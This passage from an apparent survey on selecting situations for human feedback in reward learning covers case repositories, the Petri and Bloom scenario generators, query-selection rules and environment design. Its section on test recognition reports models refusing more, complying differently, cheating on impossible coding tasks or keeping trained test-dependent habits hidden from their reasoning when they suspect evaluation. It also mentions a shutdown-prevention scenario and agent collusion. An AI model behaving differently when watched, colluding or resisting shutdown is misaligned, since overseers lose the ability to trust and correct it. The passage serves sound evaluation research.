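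With simulated teachers and the same budget of questions, DUO did better than five other methods on most of seven control tasks. On one task, it fell slightly behind a method that also favors the robot's recent behavior. DUO also selects for uncertainty and variety, and removing any of the three parts made the results worse, so the gain is not all due to on-policy questions. In the only test with a real person, one user answered 150 questions per method to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot succeeded in all ten trials with DUO but hardly ever stood up with the older method. These experiments don't show that DUO works for language models, which its developers leave to future work.

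A pool of only on-policy situations would repeat the failure in Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, where training runs almost never came near the trap. The pool should cover the situations the policy will reach after deployment, so a developer should run the policy from the starting points and in the environments it will face then, and invent situations to cover what those runs miss.

### Varying cases along dimensions that experts name

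For language models, the situations are written cases. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, describe a procedure for producing cases from real posts, expert knowledge and generated text. They want a collection of cases, each with a judgment about how an AI should respond, that could guide an AI system the way precedents guide a court. Their worked example is legal advice.

They began with 33 seed cases, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit, and edited some for clarity and anonymity. In one, the owner of a free mobile game with millions of players across the United States asks what the company's legal strategy should be. The company sells items in the game, runs ads, and collects and sells user data.

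Twenty legal experts then met in six online workshops to discuss which of five styles of AI response were appropriate for a case and what that depended on. The styles were a content warning, a refusal, general advice, specific advice that cites facts, and a follow-up question. For the game, the experts named five dimensions, including whether children play it and what data the ad providers collect.

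In the third step, GPT-4 wrote variations of a case along one dimension. The prompt included a number, and a larger number gave more cases with smaller differences between them. For the ad providers, the number three gave a case where they collect no data, one where they collect data but keep it to themselves, and one where they share it with the company.

Finally, members of the public rate how appropriate each response is, and how likely it is to harm them or others who ask the same question. They can also edit the cases, which helps catch nonsense from the language model. Feng, Chen and colleagues expect some cases to make weak precedents, either because nobody has a firm view on them or because they leave out a detail the answer depends on.

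The generator can take its own output as a starting case, so a developer could vary two dimensions together. Suppose people rate specific legal advice from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), with these made-up averages:

| Ad providers | Only adults play | Some children play |
|---|---|---|
| collect no data | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| collect data and keep it | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| collect data and share it with the company | 4.0 | 2.1 |

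A developer who started at the top left and changed one detail at a time would see ratings of 4.1, 4.0 and 4.0, and might conclude that neither dimension matters much. The rating drops sharply only when children play and the ad providers share their data.

Full crossing quickly requires a large number of ratings. With five dimensions and three settings for each, one seed case gives 243 combinations, and 33 seeds give 8,019. At five responses per case and three questions per response, having one person rate each case would take about 120,000 ratings.

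Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, objects to letting experts choose the dimensions. Two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways, and experts will vary only what they already consider important. Caputo argues that this excludes the views of groups not represented among the experts and undermines the pluralism that cases are supposed to allow. He proposes starting instead from principles the public has chosen. If people choose fairness, for example, a language model would generate situations that test what fairness means, and people would judge whether each one is a true example of it and explain why.

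Caputo wrote the essay in 2024, before anyone had used the case approach to train a language model, and has since begun working with the team behind that approach. There is no evidence that either way of choosing dimensions produces better-behaved systems. The objection seems right about questions of value, but weaker where recognizing the dimension takes expertise. For example, most people who play a mobile game wouldn't know that the answer depends on which states have privacy laws. A developer could take dimensions from both groups, since putting a case in the pool doesn't decide how people will judge it.

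### Scenario generators built for testing

Developers also generate situations to test finished models, and the tools they use could supply candidates for human feedback. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, takes a short description of a scenario, called a seed instruction. An auditor model acts out the scenario with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any software tools the model uses, and a judge model scores the transcript. *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181 seed instructions, 70 of them new, on subjects such as collusion between AI agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. To write them, researchers brainstorm widely, drop ideas that are redundant or unclear, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts.

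Anthropic has since released a third version and handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools. An add-on called Dish runs the tests with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the surrounding software of a real deployment. In the current version, *Inspect Petri*, users can write seed instructions as text files or filter the built-in ones by tag.

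Petri explores widely, whereas Bloom, another Anthropic tool that Petri now incorporates, measures one chosen behavior. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe how a model first analyzes what the behavior involves, then writes scenarios that might bring it out, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt. Another model acts out the scenarios, and a judge scores them. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated four sets of tests in only a few days, and ran them on 16 models.

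The model used to generate situations affects what ends up in the pool. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions, Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's were largely neutral. Caputo's proposal faces the same problem, because a language model would choose which examples of fairness the public sees.

Both tools end with a judge model scoring the transcripts, but a developer could have people judge them instead and use the scores to choose which transcripts to send. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that results varied most in scenarios with middling average scores, because small differences in the interaction could tip the model either way. An annotator could compare two runs of such a scenario, one with the behavior and one without. Both would come from the current policy, as the DAgger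 argument recommends. On 40 transcripts, the best judge model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores. That is probably good enough for sorting transcripts, though the team had tuned its prompts partly on that model's mistakes.

Anthropic already works in roughly this order when it looks for harmful behavior by AI agents. Researchers think up scenarios, write them as simulated deployments, and run them in Petri before a manual stage.

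A pool of only such scenarios would be lopsided, though. The generators aim to bring out misbehavior, as red teaming does, so they produce many temptations and few ordinary requests, where a model is more likely to err by being too cautious. Anthropic says that how often its seed instructions give an opening for each behavior is largely arbitrary. This matters little when comparing models, but a reward model trained on the same mix would learn from it what typical situations look like.

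### Measuring coverage and removing near-duplicates

A large pool of cases can still be narrow. In Bloom, a diversity setting of 0.2 for 50 scenarios means 10 distinct scenarios plus four variations of each. Bloom also has a model rate the variety of the whole set, and the model's ratings rose with the diversity setting. But a varied pool doesn't necessarily have good coverage, since it can still lack an important scenario.

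A developer can measure coverage by listing the dimensions and counting the combinations of settings that have at least one case. A pool with four of the six mobile-game cases covers two-thirds of the combinations. If there are too many combinations to fill, the developer can instead require that every pair of settings from different dimensions appear together in at least one case. Five dimensions with three settings each produce 90 such pairs. Eleven well-chosen cases can include them all, while covering every combination would take 243. Those 11 cases would include one with both children and data sharing, but they could miss an effect that depends on three dimensions at once.

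If logs are available, the developer can also check the pool against them. Software converts each situation into a list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar numbers, and then finds the nearest pool case for every logged one. Logged situations with no close match show where the pool has few or no cases. This check can't find situations missing from both the pool and the logs. The span test of Larian and colleagues can find some of those if the developer has listed the right features.

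Near-duplicate questions waste human answers, because the answer to one largely predicts the answer to another. Whether two questions count as duplicates depends on how one measures similarity. Each question in DUO compares two runs, and DUO calculates the difference between the rewards that the current model predicts for them at each step. It then groups questions with similar differences and keeps the one nearest the center of each group. DUO compares rewards instead of movements because a robot can fall over in many ways that look different but give the model the same information.

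This filter may discard a question the developer needs. Suppose the delivery robot's current reward model has no penalty for waking people. In one question, the robot can take a quiet path or a shorter one past a sleeper. In another, the shorter path goes past an empty bench. The predicted differences are the same in both questions, so the filter may discard the one about the sleeper. Feng, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may ignore some features of behavior.

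Filters that compare wording make the opposite mistake. The three versions of the mobile-game case differ mainly in the details about the ad providers, so a filter might keep only one, even though all three were included for that contrast. It is safer to sort cases by their settings on the known dimensions first, then remove duplicates only among cases with the same settings.

### When a model recognizes a test

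Even a pool with good coverage can mislead if the model behaves differently in those situations than in deployment. A language model may recognize a generated scenario as a test and act more carefully than it would with a real user. Annotators would then give feedback on behavior that rarely occurs in deployment and miss how the model usually behaves there.

The effect of recognizing a test varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports Aranguri and Bloom's finding that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, refused more requests on a safety benchmark because its reasoning mentioned being tested. It also cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which reasoning about a test made models less likely to take covert actions. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a finding by Knecht and colleagues that mentioning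 a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. The same paper cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, which may explain part of the disagreement. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

Suspecting a test can also shift a model's behavior in either direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that the model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. So a model may seem overcautious in a scenario that looks like a safety test and too compliant in one that looks like a skills test.

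Removing transcripts in which the model mentions a test does not reliably solve the problem. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints, notes on the kind of data a program expects, more often in test-like settings. They then resampled their main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still added type hints more often in test-like settings than in deployment-like ones, by 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model the gap was 65 points. The result shows that a search for suspicious words can miss this habit, but not how common the habit is otherwise, because the researchers had trained it into the models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from Deckenbach and colleagues that knowledge about evaluations,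 picked up in training, may make models act more safely even if they never mention a test.

Developers can make the scenarios more realistic. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote seed instructions and added a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor. Together, these reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47 percent. Kissane and colleagues instead gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. They then showed a judge model one real transcript and one artificial one, and asked which was real. The judge picked the artificial one as the real one 4.6 percent of the time before the change and 32.8 percent afterwards, compared with the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

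These materials help when the surroundings reveal that a scenario is a test, but they help less when the task itself reveals it. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, real materials alone left the figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 percent, and doing both raised it to 19 percent. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that recognition depends more on how plausible the task is than on how realistic the scenario is. This complicates collecting feedback, because the rare and serious situations that logs lack are also the ones a model is most likely to suspect are tests.

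Greater realism did not always change what the models did. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks, although they caution that a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain that it is in a test or in deployment. In Petri 2.0, several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative in the more realistic scenarios. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave came later, amid mundane material, and some models missed them. When a model misses the opportunity, the scenario no longer tests how the model would respond to it, so an annotator who approved of the model's behavior would be approving of an oversight.

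Situations taken from logs mostly avoid this problem, though real requests can look like tests too. Kissane and colleagues gave two Claude models harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and about 1 percent of the outputs contained a remark about being tested. Feedback on those outputs is still useful, because a real user who sent the same request could get the same response.

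## Ranking situations by what an answer would teach

A candidate pool usually contains far more situations than people have time to judge, so the developer needs a selection rule to rank them. Two sensible rules can rank different situations first, even in a very small example.

Suppose four reward functions, A to D, are equally likely to be the true one. In each situation the system can stop or go, and the person always gives the answer that the true reward function favors.

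| Situation | Stopping is better under | Going is better under | Loss from a wrong act | Information gain | Least expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A, B | C, D | 1 | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Y | A, B, C | D | 10 | 0.81 bits | 2.5 |
| Z | A, B, C, D | none | any | 0 bits | 0 |

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward function $r$ once the answer $y$ is known:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(r) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(r \mid x, y)\right]$$

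Here $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely options have an entropy of 2 bits, and two have an entropy of 1 bit. An answer about X always leaves two reward functions, so it gains 1 bit. An answer about Y identifies D a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three reward functions, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 1.19 bits, a gain of 0.81 bits.

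A regret rule ranks situations by the system's expected loss if it takes the action that seems best on its current beliefs. In situation X, either action has an even chance of being wrong, with a loss of 1, so the expected loss is 0.5. In situation Y, the best action is to stop, but stopping has a one-in-four chance of losing 10, so the expected loss is 2.5. The regret rule therefore selects Y, while information gain selects X because the system is less certain about the right action in X.

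Y is the better question if the developer can ask only once and the system will then meet X and Y equally often. Without an answer, the total expected regret from meeting each situation once is 3. An answer about Y reduces this to 0.25. An answer about X reduces it only to 2.5, because half the time it leaves C and D, and the system then has a 50% chance of a regret of 10 in Y. But if the system will meet X more than ten times as often as Y, X is the better question. Neither rule accounts for these frequencies, so a developer who has even a rough idea of them should include them.

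Information gain makes more sense when many questions are still to come and nobody knows which situations will matter. Suppose the pool also contains a situation that separates A and C from B and D. A developer who starts with X can always find the true reward function in two questions, while starting with Y takes 2.25 questions on average and sometimes three. With a thousand reward functions to choose from, even splits would take about 10 questions and three-to-one splits about 12.

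The two rules can also agree once people make mistakes. An equivalent formula for information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[H(y \mid x, r)\right],$$

the uncertainty about the answer minus the part that comes from the person's own inconsistency. Under the comparison model used in RLHF, with the loss as the gap in reward, a person would err 27 percent of the time in X but only once in about 22,000 answers in Y. The information gain of X falls to 0.16 bits while that of Y stays at 0.81, so both rules pick Y. They conflict most when people answer trivial questions as reliably as serious ones.

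A rule that leaves out the second term can fail completely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests an earlier rule of this kind, from Kweon and colleagues, that requests demonstrations where the expert's next move is hardest to predict. The test grid includes a "jail" square that nobody can leave. Every move there has the same result, so the expert picks one at random, and no demonstration can make the next one more predictable. With this rule, the learner requested every demonstration in the jail and learned nothing useful. When it chose demonstrations by information gain, it found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

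### Finding the environment where current beliefs do worst

Kleine Buening and colleagues built their environment design method around regret. The version for small problems, ED-BIRL, keeps a belief over reward functions and works in rounds. It draws a sample of reward functions from the belief and searches for the environment $T$ that solves

$$\max_{T} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim p}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

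An expert then demonstrates the task in that environment. The algorithm updates the belief, giving more weight to reward functions under which all the demonstrations so far are more likely, and starts the next round.

The bracket is the regret of policy $\pi$ if $R$ is the true reward function, and the outer maximum picks the worst case among the environments. The policy that does best on average over the sampled reward functions attains the inner minimum. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this is just the optimal policy for the average reward function. If the maximum is zero, that average reward function produces optimal behavior in every available environment. The developer can then stop asking, even if several reward functions still fit the answers.

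This objective avoids impossible environments. If walls surround the starting square of a maze, every policy earns the same return under any given reward function, so the regret is zero. A rule that selected environments where the system scores badly would pick such mazes repeatedly.

The objective also explains how ED-BIRL found all three goals in the maze described earlier. Once the nearest goal is known, the sampled reward functions still differ on what else is worth reaching. Regret is therefore highest in a maze where the known goal is hard to reach, so ED-BIRL places obstacles in the way of that goal. In a variant of the maze, even eight random layouts failed to reveal all three goals, because the best route kept leading to the same one.

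ED-AIRL, the version for larger problems, can't maintain a full belief. It fits a separate reward function to the demonstrations from each environment and uses this collection as a substitute. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. Each method received 50 demonstrations. The two that varied the environment could spread them over 5 of 20 available environments, or 10 in the maze. The researchers then trained new policies on the learned reward functions in 10 further environments, with these results (100 is expert performance and 0 is a random policy):

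| Task | ED-AIRL | Random environments | One fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Averaged over the four tasks, random environments improved on a fixed one by 14 points, and choosing them by regret added another 6. So most of the benefit came from varying the environment at all. ED-AIRL's leads over random selection in the maze and on Swimmer are large, but each is less than twice its standard error. One of the 20 mazes had a disabled agent that couldn't move, and ED-AIRL consistently avoided it, which is some evidence that choosing by regret is sensible. The experts in all these tests were trained programs, not people.

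### Why training curricula don't carry over

Developers of game-playing and robotic agents also choose environments, but they do so to train the agents. In curriculum learning, they order the tasks so that an agent masters easy ones before hard ones. In unsupervised environment design, an algorithm generates the tasks.

PAIRED, a method from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), does this with regret. It trains a generator that builds environments and two agents that act in them, the protagonist and the antagonist. The generator earns the difference between their scores:

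$$\text{regret} \approx \text{antagonist's score} - \text{protagonist's score}$$

The generator gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail, or for a trivial one, because both succeed. It gets the most reward for environments that the antagonist can handle and the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder environments, which produces a curriculum. Agents trained this way did better in new, difficult environments than agents trained on random environments or on ones built only to make them fail.

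PAIRED and ED-BIRL exclude hopeless environments in the same way, but the regret has different causes. In PAIRED, it arises because the protagonist lacks skill, even though it knows the reward function. In reward learning, the human expert already has the skill, and the system loses value because it doesn't know what the expert wants. The main reason to start with easy tasks therefore doesn't apply to reward learning.

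It also makes each round take much longer. PAIRED can score an episode automatically because it has the reward function, so it can improve its generator by trial and error. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that PAIRED and a 2021 successor by Gur and colleagues improve their generators slowly over thousands of episodes, while a reward learner typically gets a handful of rounds. If a demonstration took one minute, 10,000 of them would take a person about 167 hours. After five demonstrations, a generator would barely have begun to learn. Choosing environments at random is a problem for the same reason. A hundred useless mazes matter little in simulation, but if a person demonstrates in only three mazes and two are useless, most of their effort is wasted.

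Episodes that need no human input are still useful in reward learning, as long as they run before the expert is asked. ED-BIRL can test any number of policies on its sampled reward functions and involve the expert only after it has chosen an environment.

### Covering as many constraints as possible

Coverage rules need neither probabilities nor losses. Each answer gives an inequality that the reward function must satisfy, such as the delivery robot's $g > 4$, and the developer tries to collect all the inequalities that the available environments can produce. If $U$ is the set of all of them and $U(D)$ the set that follows from the answers $D$, then

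$$\text{coverage}(D) = \frac{|U(D)|}{|U|}.$$

Finding the fewest environments that reach full coverage is a set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so algorithms usually work greedily. Suppose a street can produce constraints 1 to 4, a garden 1, 2 and 5, and a railway station 5 and 6. A greedy algorithm picks the street first because it adds the most constraints, four. The station would then add two and the garden only one, so the algorithm picks the station, and all six constraints are covered. Greedy selection is not always optimal, but for a fixed number of picks it covers at least 63 percent as many constraints as the best possible picks.

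Larian and colleagues use this approach in HSCOT (hierarchical set cover optimal teaching). HSCOT first picks environments greedily until together they could produce every constraint. It then picks individual demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops within those environments, again by how many new constraints each one adds. Environments come first because they determine which constraints can be produced, as their proof about the limits of a single environment showed.

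The experiment on HSCOT used two domains, a six-by-six grid and mazes with lava. Each domain had 50 environments with the same reward function but different layouts, and 20 percent were held out for testing. The whole experiment was run ten times with new environments and new feedback. The comparison method spread the same number of queries at random over the training environments.

HSCOT's reward functions had zero regret in the held-out grids with every type of feedback, and close to zero in the held-out lava mazes. Random teaching left clear regret in every case on the grids and covered only a small fraction of the constraints, while HSCOT covered all of them. HSCOT also needed slightly fewer environments. With demonstrations, it used 4.3 grids on average, compared with 5.2 for random teaching. With emergency stops in the lava mazes, where each stop gives information about only one path,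 it used 12 compared with 15.

These results come from a teacher who already knows the true reward function. HSCOT needs that function to work out which of two paths the person would prefer, and so which inequality an answer would give. In the four-function example, if A is true, an answer about X rules out C and D, and asking about Y as well adds nothing. If D is true, an answer about Y rules out all the other functions, making the question about X redundant. A learner can't tell which case applies, because that is what it is trying to find out. HSCOT therefore shows how much good selection could gain, but a learner couldn't run it. Since HSCOT was compared only with random teaching, the results also don't show how close a learner's own rule, such as information gain or regret, would come to matching it.

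HSCOT is more realistic as a benchmark, in simulations where researchers have set the true reward function themselves, than as a way for people to teach robots. A person could use it to teach a robot efficiently only if they could write down their reward function for the algorithm, and in that case they could give the function directly to the robot.

Another weakness of counting constraints is that it treats them all as equally valuable, even when one makes another redundant. The robot's owner gave answers that imply $g > 4$ and $g > 9$. A simple count includes both, although the second implies the first. The count also doesn't reflect stakes, so an inequality about a minor delay counts as much as one about a fatal accident.

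### Ignoring differences that don't change behavior

Information gain about the reward function has a similar flaw, since it values every bit equally, including bits that make no difference to what the system does. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot can make only four moves, and walls limit where it can go. Two routes could plausibly be best. Both pass the cherry, neither reaches the pear, and they differ only in whether the robot picks up the apple or the corn. A rule that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods, although the robot only needs to know about the apple and the corn.

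Their algorithm, IDRL, generalizes this. It draws reward functions from its current belief and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of policies that might be optimal. From these it takes the pair $\pi_1, \pi_2$ whose difference in value is most uncertain, and asks the question $q$ that gives the most information about that difference:

$$q^{*} = \arg\max_{q} \; I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q\big)$$

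Here $G$ is the total reward a policy would collect and $I$ is the information gain from the answer $y$. A question can score highly even if its answer reveals little about either total, as long as it helps show which is larger.

A computer program gave all the answers in IDRL's robot tests. In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a certain point. After 20 ratings of short clips, IDRL's policy had a regret (lower is better) of 2.4 with a snake-like robot and 2.2 with a four-legged one. Choosing clips by ordinary information gain led to regrets of 13.3 and 17.2, slightly worse than choosing them at random (11.8 and 15). Its questions were spread over the whole corridor, including parts that didn't matter for improving the policy. On eight standard robot tasks with 1,400 comparisons each, IDRL was better on average but did worse than random selection on a few.

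But relevance depends on where the system will work. If someone moved a wall so that the robot could reach the pear, the robot would need to know what the pear is worth. Lindner and colleagues say that IDRL is designed to find a good policy in a single environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in others.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* has a separate rule for each aim. Reward-EIG is ordinary information gain about the reward function. PAC-EIG measures how much a demonstration is expected to reveal about where the current policy is making mistakes. For each state and alternative action, the policy's choice may be correct, slightly wrong or seriously wrong, and the rule selects the demonstration expected to be most informative about these labels. Suppose one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the only alternative is worth 1. The first action is better either way,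 so PAC-EIG gives no reason to ask for a demonstration there. An older rule by Lopes and colleagues, which measures uncertainty about the expert's exact action probabilities, ranks this state above one where the best action is in doubt.

In a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares, the basic form of PAC-EIG did about as well as Reward-EIG. A version that also weighted each state by how often the policy would visit it did much better, reaching zero regret within 50 answers. When the system could start anywhere on an 8-by-8 grid, the rules performed about equally well. Visit frequency seems to explain the difference here, as it did between X and Y.

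A proof guarantees that PAC-EIG will eventually find a policy that is probably close to optimal, but the upper bound on the number of answers it needs is too loose for planning. The bound is more than a trillion answers for a 10-by-10 grid with four moves, the same fairly reliable expert, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 90 percent chance of regret below 0.1.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify which differences matter. The designer supplies a function $f(r, r')$ that measures how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand, for instance by whether they rank a set of paths in the same order. The rule then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn from the updated belief should be most alike:

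$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \; \mathbb{E}_{y} \; \mathbb{E}_{r, r' \mid x, y}\left[f(r, r')\right]$$

In the four-function example, the rule picks X if $f$ counts the situations in which two reward functions favor the same act, and Y if $f$ also weights each disagreement by the loss. Either way, the system would not use a question to distinguish A from B, which favor the same act in all three situations.

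The paths used to compute $f$ can come from the setting where the system will work, even if people answer questions only about another setting. In one simulation, the system learned where to hold a spoon for a patient from comparisons involving one model of robot arm, then applied what it learned to another model. In a second, it learned standards of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and was tested on a philosophy forum. In both, choosing questions by this rule produced reward functions that carried over better than those learned using ordinary information gain. The answers came from simulated people, and about 95 percent of the answers agreed with the true reward function. To use the rule, a developer needs examples from deployment but no human judgments of them. Such examples are much easier to obtain than the full list of frequencies in the regret formula.

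Villin and colleagues bring information and regret together in the choice of environments. They score an environment $P$ by

$$g(P) = \max_{v} \frac{v^{\top} \mathcal{H}_P \, v}{v^{\top} \mathcal{H}_k \, v},$$

where $v$ is some aspect of the reward function, such as how much worse lava is than grass. The numerator measures how strongly the expert's behavior in $P$ depends on that aspect, and the denominator how much the demonstrations so far have already revealed about it. Once the learner has a reasonable first estimate, its regret in $P$ is at most about $g(P)$ times an error term that is the same for all environments. The environment with the most left to teach is therefore also the one with the weakest guarantee. The two coincide because the method assumes an expert whose errors follow a known pattern and become rarer as the stakes rise, the same assumption that reconciled the two rules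 for X and Y.

They compared a rule based on this idea with Kleine Buening and colleagues' regret rule. They used each method to collect 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, some of them nearly redundant, and then measured the worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments. The information rule had a shortfall of 12.6, the regret rule 16.5, taking the environments in turn 19.6, and a single fixed environment 24.4. Careful selection helped less when the ten environments were all about equally different from one another. In that case, taking them in turn (3.2) was nearly as good as the information rule (2.9) and slightly better than the regret rule (3.3).

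The information rule also often picked mazes with no reachable goal, which the regret rule would avoid. An expert who follows the assumed pattern wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. But a real person might stand still or give up, and a learner built on the assumed pattern would then draw the wrong conclusion.

### What the ranking costs to compute

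Many of these rules share CRED's drawback of having to train a large number of policies. ED-AIRL trains one policy for every pairing of a candidate environment with an earlier reward estimate, plus one per candidate environment for the combined estimate. Choosing nine environments after the first, with ten candidates each time, takes 540 training runs. On the simulated robots, five rounds took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

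IDRL took about 40 hours on the corridor tasks, while simpler rules took two or three. IDRL needed roughly two hours of computing per question, which is too long for a person to wait. Updating the set of candidate policies only once, at the start, cut the time to 20 hours for the snake-like robot and 10 for the four-legged one. Regret rose to 7.6 and 12, respectively, but was still lower than with random questions.

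Villin and colleagues reduce the computation needed by reusing policies that the learner has to train anyway. They also describe a version that picks all the environments before collecting any demonstrations. It can't adapt its choices to what the demonstrations show, but a developer could schedule them all for one session.

Tracking the belief is another bottleneck, because exact methods that work on small grids become too slow when a system's position and speed can take any value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces them with an approximation that a neural network can learn. On small grids, selecting demonstrations with this approximation worked almost as well as using a much slower method. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, information gain and a rule based on the risk of high regret both did substantially better than random selection.

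A developer can also use a cruder ranking that doesn't require training a policy for every possible reward function. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) considers a robot that has to learn which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase. The method groups similar states and asks about at least one from each group. It then returns most often to the groups where the latest answers differed most from the robot's predictions. It chooses the type of query after choosing the states, taking into account how much work each type is for the person and how likely they are to respond. The method worked well in four simulated domains, but it assumes that people's answers are always accurate. If a careless answer contradicted a correct prediction, the robot would keep returning to states it already understood.

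## Finding situations in which the current system fails

Developers often have a reward function or policy that works in every situation they have tried, and want to find a situation where it fails before a user does. They can then ask people what the system should have done there. Searching for failures often leads to the same situations as trying to learn as much as possible from each answer.

### What a hand-written reward function leaves open

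*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward function that favors reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She never thought about lava, so when the robot comes across some, her reward function gives it an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive into it.

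Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, and only in the environments she had in mind. They assume that a designer tends to pick weights $\tilde w$ that lead to good behavior in the training environment $\tilde M$, judged by the true weights $w^{*}$:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^{*}, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*} \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

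Here $\xi$ is the path the robot takes in $\tilde M$ when it follows the stated weights, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the features along that path, such as squares of grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. If $\tilde M$ has no lava, every path has a lava count of zero, so Alice would have been equally likely to write the same reward function whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care.

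Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each step, and it can reach the target in 6 steps across one square of lava or in 10 steps around it. The robot can infer the reward for a step from Alice's reward function, but it learns nothing about lava. Suppose it considers rewards of −20, 0 and +20 for lava equally likely. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward still drives across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considers possible. In the worst case, the lava route gives a total reward of −26 and the detour gives −10, so the robot takes the detour.

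This caution would make the robot avoid the unfamiliar square even if the square held a pot of gold. In the example, the robot always scores −10 by taking the detour. If it could ask Alice first, it would score −10, −6 or +14 depending on her answer, for an average of about −0.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions like this to be key to dealing with badly specified rewards.

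They tested the cautious robot in simulation, on training maps of dirt and grass and test maps with 5 percent lava. It reliably avoided the lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also did well with 50 raw sensor readings, none of which identified lava. It did worse when Alice based her reward function on the output of a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. This made the inference harder because the robot had to find a weighted sum of the raw readings that matched behavior planned on the classified map, and work out how uncertain that sum was. No human designers took part in these tests.

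### Proposing edge cases to the designer

An engineer tuning a self-driving car usually tests a reward function until the car misbehaves, then revises the function and tests again. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have an algorithm propose the next scene to examine, so the engineer doesn't have to find it by chance.

The designer starts by writing a reward function that works in a few scenes. The algorithm then updates its belief about the true reward function, using Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of a designer and adding the scores over all the scenes so far. It represents this belief as 500 sampled reward functions. It draws 64 candidate scenes at random, works out how each of the 500 functions would make the car drive in each scene, and proposes the scene with the highest information gain. The designer revises the reward function to handle that scene, and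 the process repeats from the belief update. Each proposal required solving 32,000 planning problems, which took about four minutes.

In the test task, the car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane highway with two other cars and two traffic cones on it. The reward function is a weighted sum of six features, such as speed and closeness to other cars. The scenes differ only in where the cars and cones start, but there are about 274,000, too many for anyone to check by hand.

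He and Dragan first used simulated designers, programs that wrote slightly imperfect reward functions based on a known true one. They compared their method with picking scenes at random and with picking the hardest-looking ones, as measured by

$$\text{difficulty} = \sum_i \frac{1}{d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the car to each other car or cone. Their method led to lower regret in new scenes than either alternative. It also proposed the scenes where the current reward estimate had the highest regret compared with its average in deployment, although its formula doesn't look for failures.

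Information gain is high in situations where the reward functions still under consideration favor different ways of driving. In those situations, the current best guess has a good chance of being wrong.

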